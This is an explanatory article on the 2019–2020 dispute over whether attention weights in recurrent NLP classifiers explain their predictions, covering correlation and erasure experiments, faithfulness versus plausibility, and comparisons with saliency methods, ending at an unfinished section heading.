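# The dispute over attention weights as explanations (2019–2020) and its bearing on mechanistic interpretability

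## Attention weights and the claim that they explain predictions

By the late 2010s, most leading systems in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, were neural networks. These networks turn words into lists of numbers, called vectors, and learn from examples how to compute an answer from them. It is hard to work out why a network gives a particular answer, but one component, the attention mechanism, seemed to show why. It computes a weight for each position in a text. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Researchers began displaying the text with each word shaded by its weight, and many treated the dark words as the reason for the answer.

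Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, criticised the use of attention weights to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed their evidence in *Attention is not not Explanation*, and other researchers then argued over what an explanation has to do. Similar questions later came up in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by identifying the internal components and computations that produce its behaviour.

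### The classifier

The model at the centre of the dispute sorts texts into classes, for example film reviews into negative and positive. In Jain and Wallace's main version, a lookup table turns each word into a vector. An encoder, here a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), then turns these into new vectors called hidden states, one per position. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, which processes the text one word at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. A bidirectional LSTM does this once in each direction, so the hidden state hₜ at position t depends on the word there and potentially on every other word. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer computes the prediction from the weighted sum.

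In formulas, for a text of T words:

- score: eₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ)
- weight: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)
- weighted sum: s = Σₜ αₜ hₜ
- prediction: ŷ = σ(θ · s)

The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The softmax turns scores into weights by making every score positive and dividing by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and in a two-class task the result is read as the probability of the positive class. When the task involves a second text, such as a question about a passage, the score also depends on a vector for that text, the query Q, and becomes v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q). *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that with only one text, the query is either another trained constant or absent. Training adjusts v, W, θ and any other parameters together to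 make the predictions accurate, and does not reward weights for being good explanations.

The following example uses the three words *what a waste* and invented numbers. Each hidden state has two entries, though real ones have a hundred or more, and θ is (2, −1).

| Word | Hidden state hₜ | Score eₜ | exp(eₜ) | Weight αₜ | θ · hₜ | αₜ × (θ · hₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.11 | −1 | −0.11 |
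| a | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 2 | +0.14 |
| waste | (−2, 1) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.82 | −5 | −4.10 |

The weighted sum s is (−1.57, 0.93). Its dot product with θ is −4.07, the total of the last column. Applying σ gives 0.017, so the classifier assigns this text a 1.7% probability of being positive.

### From weights to heatmaps

To draw a heatmap, a researcher prints the text and shades each word in proportion to its weight. In the example, *waste* comes out dark and the other two words nearly white. It is natural to conclude that the model classified the text as negative because of *waste*. Each word has exactly one weight, the weights look like shares of a whole, and the dark words are often the ones a person would have picked.

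But the display leaves out part of the computation. The last column of the table depends on the hidden state and θ as well as the weight, and it can be positive or negative, whereas a weight is never negative. In the example, the word *a* has some weight and pushes the prediction towards positive, but a heatmap would show it as a slightly weaker reason for the negative verdict.

Jain and Wallace open with a heatmap of this kind for a film review that ends with a complaint about "a waste of time". The classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap highlights *waste*. Next to it they show the same review with a different set of weights, which they searched for and substituted for the model's own. This heatmap highlights *was*, but the prediction is still 0.01. They remark that the two words cannot both be the one responsible for the prediction.

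### Who had claimed that attention explains

Bastings and Filippova trace the habit of treating attention weights as explanations back to machine translation, where attention first became widely known. For their 2014 translation model, Bahdanau and colleagues displayed which source words had high weights as the model produced each word, and the paired words were often translations of each other. Jain and Wallace list six works from 2015 to 2018 as examples of the claim that attention makes models interpretable. In one of these, *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Xu, Ba and colleagues built models that write captions for images and counted the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage of attention. The list also includes a 2016 paper by Martins and Astudillo on a sparse alternative to softmax, a 2017 paper by Xie and colleagues on filling gaps in knowledge bases, and Lei's 2017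 doctoral thesis on interpretable models for NLP. Jain and Wallace add that they do not mean to single anyone out, since one of them had himself presented attention as providing interpretability.

The two medical papers on the list show how much the claim varied. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) predicted heart failure from the records of about 264,000 patients. They already recognized that recurrence in the hidden states of the standard design made interpretation difficult. In their model, each visit's vector is a linear function of the codes recorded at that visit, and the recurrent networks only compute the weights. The input to the final layer is then a sum over individual codes, so one can calculate how much each code in each visit adds to the score for a diagnosis. This calculation treats the weights as fixed, although they come from networks that process many visits.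 Choi and colleagues did not treat the visit weights alone as an explanation, because they wrote that these weights show which visit was influential but not why.

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) made the bolder claim in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. (Wiegreffe also co-wrote the 2019 rebuttal.) Their model assigns billing codes to hospital discharge summaries, with a separate set of attention weights for every code, and they wanted it to "explain why it predicted each code". To test the explanations, they showed a physician the snippets of text that four methods ranked highest for each of 100 predicted codes. The physician marked a snippet informative if it adequately explained the presence of the code, and could mark especially good ones highly informative. He rated 46 of the snippets chosen by attention informative and 22 highly informative, compared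 with 36 and 13 for a plain convolutional network without attention, and 41 and 18 for logistic regression.

The fourth method got 48 and 20, about the same as attention, without using the model. It picked the phrase most similar to the official description of the code. It had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases, about 12% of the test set, in which no phrase matched. Still, its scores show that a snippet can satisfy a physician without any connection to how the model arrived at the code. The test measured whether the highlighted text justifies the code, not whether the model relied on that text.

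Jain and Wallace summarise the common view with a quotation from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They leave out the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition "at least" for tasks such as translation or summarisation, in which the model aligns parts of the output with parts of the input. Jain and Wallace tested classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and left translation and summarisation for later. Their results therefore bear much less on Li and colleagues' narrower claim than on the broad claim that many people made.

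### A weight on a hidden state is not a weight on a word

The attention weight αₜ applies to the hidden state hₜ, but a heatmap shows it on the word at position t. This can mislead because a bidirectional LSTM's hₜ also contains information about the surrounding words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a short piece for a general audience, Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector at the position of *movie* that owes 80% of its content to *movie* and 20% to *the* and *good*. Shading only *movie* would hide the contribution of the other two words. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing also explains their own results.

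In the three-word example, mixing can make the prediction much less sensitive to the attention weights. Suppose the LSTM has carried most of what matters about *waste* into its neighbours, so that the hidden states are (−1.8, 0.9), (−1.9, 1.0) and (−2, 1). With the same weights as before, the probability of a positive review is 0.007. Swapping the weights of *what* and *waste* makes the heatmap darkest on *what* but raises the probability only to 0.010. With the hidden states in the table, which mix much less, the same swap raises the probability from 0.017 to 0.23.

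How closely trained LSTMs resemble either case is an empirical question. Wiegreffe and Pinter note in their rebuttal that a hidden state usually reflects the word at its own position to a noticeable degree. Jain and Wallace also tested a model whose encoder computes each hidden state from a single word vector by a simple projection, so that a weight on a hidden state is a weight on a word. Its attention weights agreed much better with other measures of a word's importance than the LSTMs' weights did. Mullenbach and colleagues' model lies somewhere in between, because its convolutional encoder combines each word with a short window of neighbours, and their snippets were whole phrases.

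The view that attention weights explain predictions has nonetheless persisted. In *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) call each weight a direct indication of how important a feature vector is relative to the others. This claim is suitably limited, because it is about feature vectors rather than words. But they also say that the weights can deepen one's understanding of how inputs relate to outputs, and gaining that understanding from the weights requires knowing what the encoder has mixed into each vector.

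### Faithful and plausible explanations

The physician's ratings and the heatmap of *waste* raise two separate questions, and much of the dispute came from confusing them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the terms the field now commonly uses. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

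Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a system that predicts rain. An explanation that cites air pressure and cloud formations is plausible, unlike one that cites the anger of the god of thunder. But if the system really does base its forecasts on the god of thunder, then the second explanation is the faithful one, and the developer needs it to fix the system. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, count a model as interpretable even if its output is wrong, as long as it gives a true account of what produced that output.

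Jain and Wallace test whether attention weights show why the model made its prediction (faithfulness), not whether a person finds the heatmap convincing (plausibility). Much of the work they criticise never specified which of the two it meant. Mullenbach and colleagues said they wanted to explain why their model predicted a medical code, which is a question of faithfulness, but they tested plausibility.

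### Measuring how much a prediction or a heatmap changes

Several of the experiments change the weights and look at what happens to the prediction, so they need one number for how far the prediction moved and another for how far the weights moved. For predictions Jain and Wallace use total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

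The sum runs over the classes. With two classes, TVD is the size of the change in the probability of either one. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when all the probability is on one class in the first prediction and on another in the second.

For weights they use Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two, written ᾱ:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL[α₁ ‖ ᾱ] + ½ KL[α₂ ‖ ᾱ]

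KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a sum over positions: KL[p ‖ q] = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ). JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no position gets weight in both sets.

Swapping the weights of *what* and *waste* produces a JSD of 0.31 in both versions of the example, but the TVD is 0.21 with the hidden states in the table and 0.003 with the heavily mixed ones. Jain and Wallace worry about a large JSD with a tiny TVD because it means two quite different heatmaps go with practically the same prediction. Serrano and Smith apply JSD to output distributions, to measure how much a prediction changes, so their JSD values are not comparable with those in the other two papers.

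### The order of events, and the models involved

Jain and Wallace posted their paper in February 2019 and presented it in June at NAACL, a major computational linguistics conference. Wiegreffe and Pinter first replied in a blog post, and after the online discussion that followed, Jain and Wallace revised their paper to address some of the objections. Serrano and Smith, working independently, published in June 2019. After experiments that set attention weights to zero, they concluded that attention is only a noisy guide to what matters to a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full paper, which responds to Jain and Wallace's revised version, followed in August and appeared at the EMNLP conference in November. It included controls that they thought the original experiments lacked.

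In April 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg turned from attention to the broader question of what evidence could show that an explanation is faithful. In October 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone who wants to know which input words mattered to a prediction would use attention when other methods are designed for that purpose.

The central experiments in this dispute used recurrent networks, although people who know attention from today's language models sometimes describe it as a dispute about transformers, the architecture behind those models. Jain and Wallace drew their main conclusions from bidirectional LSTMs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used a single-layer bidirectional LSTM throughout their main setup. Serrano and Smith used a related recurrent network, the bidirectional GRU, along with convolutional encoders and models with no encoder. In some of their models, the final attention weights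 are assigned to whole sentences. One likely source of the confusion is that Jain and Wallace also tried the scoring formula from the original transformer paper, a scaled dot product of hidden state and query, and got broadly similar results, but they applied it on top of an LSTM.

The difference in architecture affects what the weights could mean. Bastings and Filippova point out that the classifiers in the debate have a single attention mechanism, which comes after the encoder has already mixed information across words. A transformer has many attention mechanisms in successive layers, and they do the mixing themselves. Jain and Wallace accordingly limit their conclusion to models built on recurrent networks.

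## Whether attention weights track the inputs that matter

If a heatmap shows why a model gave its answer, the dark words should be the ones that influenced the answer most. Jain and Wallace test this in their first experiment. They rank the words of a text by attention weight and by a separate measure of influence, then check how well the rankings agree. One measure of influence is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. The other is leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting a word.

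### How the comparison works

The model receives each word as a list with one entry for every word in its vocabulary. The entry for the word itself is 1 and all the others are 0. For each test text, Jain and Wallace take these steps:

1. Run the model and record the attention weights αₜ and the prediction ŷ.
2. For each position t, calculate the gradient score gₜ = |∂ŷ/∂xₜ|, where xₜ is the entry that equals 1 for the word at that position.
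3. For each position t, delete the word, run the model on the shortened text, and record the total variation distance between the new prediction and the old one.
4. Calculate Kendall's τ between the weights and the gradient scores, and between the weights and the leave-one-out scores.

Kendall's τ goes through every pair of words and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs in the opposite order, with no ties, then

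τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

In step 2, Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed, so the gradient includes a word's effect on the prediction through the hidden states but not through the weights. They argue in an appendix that this is the natural choice because they want to know how much the output depends on a word given the attention shown in the heatmap. For leave-one-out, the model computes new weights for the shortened text, and they report comparable results.

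The consequences of fixing the weights are easiest to see if the encoder is a plain projection that does not mix words. The gradient score then works out as

gₜ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) · αₜ · |θ · hₜ|

Jain and Wallace's non-mixing encoder also sets negative entries to zero, and the formula still holds for it if the projection has no constant term. The attention weight is therefore a factor in the gradient score, and the two rankings can only differ because |θ · hₜ| varies from word to word. These are the scores for the invented example *what a waste*, which the classifier called negative:

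| Word | Attention weight | Gradient score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.11 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| a | 0.07 | 0.0022 | 0.006 |
| waste | 0.82 | 0.067 | 0.52 |

All three columns score *waste* far above the other words. Attention ranks *what* above *a*, while the other scores put *a* very slightly ahead. Two of the three word pairs are in the same order, so τ is only 0.33, even though the order of *what* and *a* matters little to someone reading the heatmap.

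With an LSTM, the word at position t also affects the hidden states at other positions. Its gradient score is the absolute value of a sum over all the hidden states, with each term multiplied by that state's attention weight, so the word's own weight αₜ affects only one of many terms. The attention weight and the gradient score can therefore diverge for the most important word as well as for unimportant ones.

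### The correlations

The table gives average values of τ from Jain and Wallace's results. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for the two classes.

| Task | Average length in words | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, non-mixing encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), single sentences | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
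| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anemia type, from hospital records | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN question answering | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI, natural language inference | 14 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.44 |

On IMDB, attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order with the BiLSTM, and about 83% with the non-mixing encoder. On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's figure is only 54% to 57%, compared with 50% by chance. But that dataset is a weak test case, because Wiegreffe and Pinter later found that the classifier did almost as well with equal weights on every word.

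Nearly all the correlations on the long texts are statistically significant, but only about 60% of those on SST are. Jain and Wallace attribute the difference to length, since a long text has enough words for even a weak correlation to be significant. On the question-answering tasks, the non-mixing models had higher correlations than the BiLSTMs but were markedly less accurate.

Jain and Wallace saw better agreement on the diabetes task and the task about drug reactions in tweets. They suggest this is because a few words in these texts reliably indicate the positive class. Their numbers only partly fit this explanation. For the tweets, τ with leave-one-out is higher in the positive class (0.40 against 0.29), but for diabetes it is lower (0.38 against 0.44).

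Jain and Wallace admit that any threshold for how strongly attention should correlate with other measures of importance is subjective. They also say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not "ground truth", and that people can find them hard to interpret in a nonlinear network. But they argue that attention agrees poorly with several measures whose meaning is at least clear, and that this should make practitioners hesitate to treat attention weights as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who contest most of the rest of the paper, call these experiments "convincing" and do not dispute them.

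### Whether unimportant words hide the agreement

A film review contains many words that hardly matter, and Kendall's τ gives a disagreement about two of them as much weight as one about the decisive word. Jain and Wallace accept that this noise may lower their correlations, but they doubt that it explains them. Gradient and leave-one-out scores also rank the unimportant words, yet they agree with each other better than either does with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. (SNLI was an exception in the comparison with leave-one-out.) Attention weights also agree better with leave-one-out scores, by about 0.375 on average, when the encoder does not mix information between words.

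So noise probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, but the dark words in the heatmaps could still be the ones that matter most. Gradients and leave-one-out both estimate a word's effect on the output, so they may rank the minor words alike even where attention does not, as they do with *what* and *a*. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree with the other scores only on the top k words, but they say it would be hard to choose k and to compare lists that contain different words.

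Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, first repeated the original experiment with new code and got somewhat lower correlations, for example 0.24 and 0.32 with gradients on IMDB. Then they replaced the softmax with a sparse alternative that gives many words a weight of exactly zero. They compared the rankings using a top-k version of τ from Jain and Wallace's code, with k set to the number of words with non-zero weights.

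With the additive scoring formula that Jain and Wallace mainly used, τ was between 0.72 and 0.91 for the words with non-zero weights and between 0.21 and 0.34 for all words. This supports the idea that a heatmap can pick out the right few words and still get a poor τ, but the effect was not reliable. With scaled dot-product scoring, τ was between 0.44 and 0.65 on IMDB and between 0.01 and 0.26 on SST. The high averages also had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5, so agreement must have been poor for many individual texts. For ordinary softmax attention with additive scoring, τ was between 0.26 and 0.42 when only the top words were counted. Jain and Wallace's result for the models they studied therefore holds up fairly well against this objection.

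Neely and Schouten also mention Bui and colleagues (2019), who trained a classifier to recognise algorithms from their code. The average correlation between its attention weights and the effect of removing individual statements was 0.65.

### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith use an easier test. They check only whether the hidden states with high attention weights matter most to the final layer, and ignore what the encoder has mixed into each hidden state.

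Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers on four datasets with five or ten classes each. One dataset consists of questions sorted by topic, and the other three consist of reviews sorted by rating. Half of the models attend directly to words. The others are hierarchical attention networks, which first combine words into sentence vectors and then attend to sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer. For each dataset and design, they trained one model with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder and one with no encoder, so 16 models have an encoder.

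To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1 again. Without this renormalisation, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. They then run the final layer on the new weighted sum.

Serrano and Smith (2019) first removed one item at a time, either the one with the highest attention weight or a random one. Removing the highest-weighted item usually changed the output distribution more, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

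Serrano and Smith also counted how often each removal changed the model's decision, meaning the class with the highest probability. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. When only one did, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence. So few decisions may have changed partly because the evidence is spread over the text, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences. They were still surprised, because these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer.

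They therefore went on to remove several items in sequence. They rank the items, remove them one by one from the top, and note what fraction they have removed when the decision first changes. Ideally they would compare this with the smallest set whose removal changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every subset, and the number of subsets grows exponentially. Instead they compare four orderings:

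- random order;
- attention weight, highest first;
- the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each attention weight, highest first;
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight, highest first.

If removing items in some other order regularly changes the decision after fewer removals than removing them by attention weight, highest first, then the highest weights are not on the items the decision depends on most. Serrano and Smith exclude texts with only one item, and texts whose decision stays the same even when they replace the whole weighted sum with zeros.

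Attention often did better than random order in the models with encoders, but the gradient ordering usually did better still. In 10 of the 16 models, the gradient ordering needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where it needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals by a few more.

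Part of the gradient's advantage comes from its sign. Removing an item that counts against the decision, like *a* in *what a waste*, makes the decision firmer. Such an item has a negative gradient, so ranking by gradient puts it last, but an attention weight does not show whether an item counts for or against the decision. The product of the weight and the gradient has a further advantage in this test because it is the usual first-order estimate of how much the top class's probability would fall if the weight went to zero, which is close to what the experiment measures.

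Attention weights still contain useful information. Serrano and Smith report in an appendix that in 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than removing only the item with the highest gradient. In all 24, removing the item with the highest product of the two changed more decisions than removing the item with the highest attention weight. So the weights helped to find the single most important item, and the gradient's advantage came mostly from texts where several items had to be removed.

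Whatever order the words were removed in, decisions often changed late. Some models that attend to hundreds of words kept their decision until nearly all of those words had been removed. Serrano and Smith point out that an explanation made of hundreds of words would be of little use to a person, even if it were the smallest possible set.

### What happens without an encoder

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words across many hidden states. Consistent with this, decisions changed after fewer removals in word-level models with convolutional encoders, which mix only nearby words, and the fraction that had to be removed fell sharply in models with no encoder. In these models, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, although the product of the two was often better than both.

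This fits Jain and Wallace's result for the non-mixing encoder, and in these models the two tests are nearly the same. If each hidden state depends on only one word, deleting a word leaves the other hidden states and their scores unchanged. The softmax then spreads the weight over the remaining words in the same proportions as before, just as zeroing and renormalising does.

Serrano and Smith's models without encoders showed better agreement but were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones. Their decisions were also more fragile in general, since random removal changed them sooner. Bastings and Filippova describe a way to keep the encoder. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) noticed that an LSTM's hidden states are very similar to one another, so they trained LSTMs to have more varied states. Erasing the highly weighted states then changed decisions more easily, which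 is further evidence that mixing was a large part of the problem.

### Erased inputs are unlike the training data

The leave-one-out test and Serrano and Smith's test both measure importance by removing something and checking how the output changes. But the output can change because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model was trained on, even if the removed part was unimportant.

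Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image classification. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the original network's drop in accuracy was weak evidence of how important the missing pixels were.

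They also built an artificial dataset with 16 input features, only 4 of them informative, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the supposedly important inputs from both the training and the test data, trains a new model, and measures how far its accuracy drops. They acknowledge that this evaluates a different model from the one the importance scores described. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered data, and the original model may never have used that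 information. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) also raises the objection to erasure without retraining, for models that classify time series.

This probably does little to weaken the evidence about attention from Jain and Wallace's long texts, because a 179-word review with one word missing still looks like a review. Deleting a word from a 14-word sentence changes the input more. But their gradient scores don't involve any deletion, and the correlations with attention were similarly weak.

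Serrano and Smith's test is more open to the objection that it gives the final layer unfamiliar inputs. Renormalising keeps the weighted sum at an ordinary size, and the sum is still an average of hidden states from a real text. But many of the model's decisions changed only after they had removed most of the weights, which leaves the final layer with combinations that the attention mechanism would hardly ever produce. Neely and Schouten object more generally to altering the weights after training, since the model's parts learned to work together. All four removal orderings have the same problem, so comparing them still has some value. But an ordering could also change decisions after fewer removals because it produces unfamiliar combinations sooner.

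The same difficulty affects the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of later NLP benchmarks, which are also computed by deleting words. It is one reason to replace an internal value with one from another run, as in activation patching, rather than with zero.

### The case for saliency methods

Saliency methods score each input by its effect on a particular prediction. Bastings and Filippova observe that people who use attention to find out which words mattered are usually model developers, who need a faithful answer. Saliency methods typically cover the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, while attention weights reflect only one point in it. Bastings and Filippova also ask why researchers who judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients don't use the gradients instead.

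They discuss three families of methods:

- **Gradient methods.** The size of the gradient at a word vector shows how sensitive the output is to changes in that vector. The dot product of the gradient and the vector, known as gradient × input, estimates what the word contributed. (Jain and Wallace's gradient score is the absolute value of this product.) Because gradients can be close to zero in a well-trained network even for important inputs, integrated gradients averages them along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input.
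- **Propagation methods.** These start from the output score and distribute it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each input word has a share.
- **Occlusion methods.** These blank out or delete one word at a time and record the change, as leave-one-out does.

Attention isn't much more convenient either. Computing the gradient takes one line of code in a standard framework and one backward pass after the forward pass, although occlusion needs a separate run for every word. Even in machine translation, where the habit of reading attention weights began, Ding and colleagues (2019) got better word alignments from saliency methods than from attention. Bastings and Filippova conclude that for this goal and this user "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention". They still consider the role of attention inside a model a good research topic and allow that attention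 may help other users with other goals.

Bastings and Filippova's argument against attention holds up well because it rests on what the weights are. Their recommendation to use saliency methods also needs evidence that the methods give the answer they are meant to give. They do not endorse any particular method, and they acknowledge that occlusion produces out-of-distribution inputs, that some methods are unreliable, and that a list of per-word scores explains a nonlinear model only in a narrow sense.

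The evidence on reliability is worse than these concessions suggest, though much of it comes from images. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, three standard methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who compared the saliency maps of trained image models with maps from models that had random parameters or had learned from random labels. Only two of the saliency methods fully passed. The others produced very similar maps in both cases, so the maps couldn't have depended much on what the model had learned. Chaszczewicz adds that later work traced some of these failures to the particular combination of network and task,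 so failing the test does not rule out a method in general.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 finding by Camburu and colleagues that, on text, the popular methods LIME and SHAP tend to rank a word that contributes nothing as the most important.

### Importance scores that disagree with one another

In the main experiment of *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues compare five saliency methods with one another, as Jain and Wallace had compared such methods with attention. The five are LIME, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. LIME masks random words in many copies of the text and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. DeepLIFT scores each word by how far the network's internal values differ from those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate SHAP, which divides the prediction among the words by a rule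 from game theory. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, so the averages leave out comparisons between a method and its own variant.

They applied the methods to a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets. For DistilBERT, they condensed the attention weights from all layers into one score per word. These are the average values of τ over all words:

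| | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with saliency methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate explanations. If agreement were the standard, at most one of the methods could be close to the ideal explanation for DistilBERT, and the experiment does not show which one.

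This argument is persuasive for transformers, where attention agrees with the saliency methods slightly better than they agree with one another. It therefore makes no sense to single out attention for disagreeing. Even the two approximations to SHAP disagree on DistilBERT, with τ between 0.04 and 0.18 depending on the dataset.

The BiLSTM results suggest the opposite, at least for single texts. On the two film-review datasets, the saliency methods agree with one another at 0.44 to 0.87, excluding comparisons between variants of the same method, while attention agrees with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. LIME masks words and integrated gradients follows gradients, so a shared technique doesn't explain all of the agreement among saliency methods. This is close to Jain and Wallace's original argument that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than with attention.

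The contrast is weaker for pairs of sentences. On SNLI, attention in the BiLSTM matches DeepLIFT better (0.32) than integrated gradients does (0.25), and Jain and Wallace also found their exception on this dataset. Their correlation test is therefore decent evidence about BiLSTMs that classify single texts, but not about other cases.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, add two arguments that do not depend on the averages. The first is again the problem of the unimportant words. In a sentence from a film review, almost all the methods highlight *technically* and the heatmaps look much alike, but the average τ is 0.01. The second is that there may be no single correct ranking. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it is not obvious which matters more, and several rankings could be equally faithful.

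Their advice on what to do instead is less convincing. In 2021, they recommended testing specific properties of explanations. In 2022, they recommended trying various methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition, possibly alongside such tests. These judgments measure how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model.

Comparing only the top words does not always remove the disagreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines several measures of disagreement, some of them for the top k features or for user-selected features. Neely and colleagues report that it found considerable disagreement on tables, text and images, whether k was fixed or varied with the input. One of its measures, pairwise rank agreement, is the fraction of feature pairs that two explanations rank in the same order, so its chance level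 is 0.5, whereas that of τ is 0.

*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compares explanation methods for text summarisation. On the XSum dataset, attention and DeepLIFT had the highest pairwise rank agreement, 0.75, while attention and LIME had 0.54. If this measure is the share of input pairs that two methods rank in the same order, attention and LIME agreed barely more than two unrelated rankings would. In the DistilBERT classifiers, attention and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.13 to 0.25, meaning they ranked only 57% to 63% of pairs in the same order. How well attention matches a given saliency method therefore varies considerably with the model and the task, and a developer who follows Bastings and Filippova's advice to use saliency methods still has to find out which one to trust for their model.

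## Whether different attention weights can give the same prediction

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace replace the attention weights a trained model computed for a text and check whether the prediction changes. They either shuffle the original weights or search for weights that are as different from them as possible. They reason that if a heatmap shows why the model gave its answer, a very different heatmap should go with a different answer. If the answer stays the same, the second heatmap could equally well be the explanation, even though it highlights other words.

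### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, Jain and Wallace run the model once and keep the hidden states. They then randomly shuffle the attention weights, recompute the weighted sum and the prediction, and record the total variation distance (TVD) from the original prediction. They do this 100 times per text and take the median. The encoder doesn't run again, so any change in the prediction comes from the weights alone.

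Jain and Wallace plot each text's median change in prediction against its largest original weight. Shuffling nearly equal weights barely changes the prediction, so the informative texts are those with at least one large weight, where a heatmap would highlight a word or two. Many of these texts had a small median change. For the film review whose heatmap highlights *waste*, the median was 0.006. They present these results as plots and don't report what share of texts had a small change.

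One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where shuffling changed the predictions a lot for the positive class. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out another in Jain and Wallace's plots, where shuffling did not easily change the predictions for question answering on CNN articles.

### Searching for the most different weights

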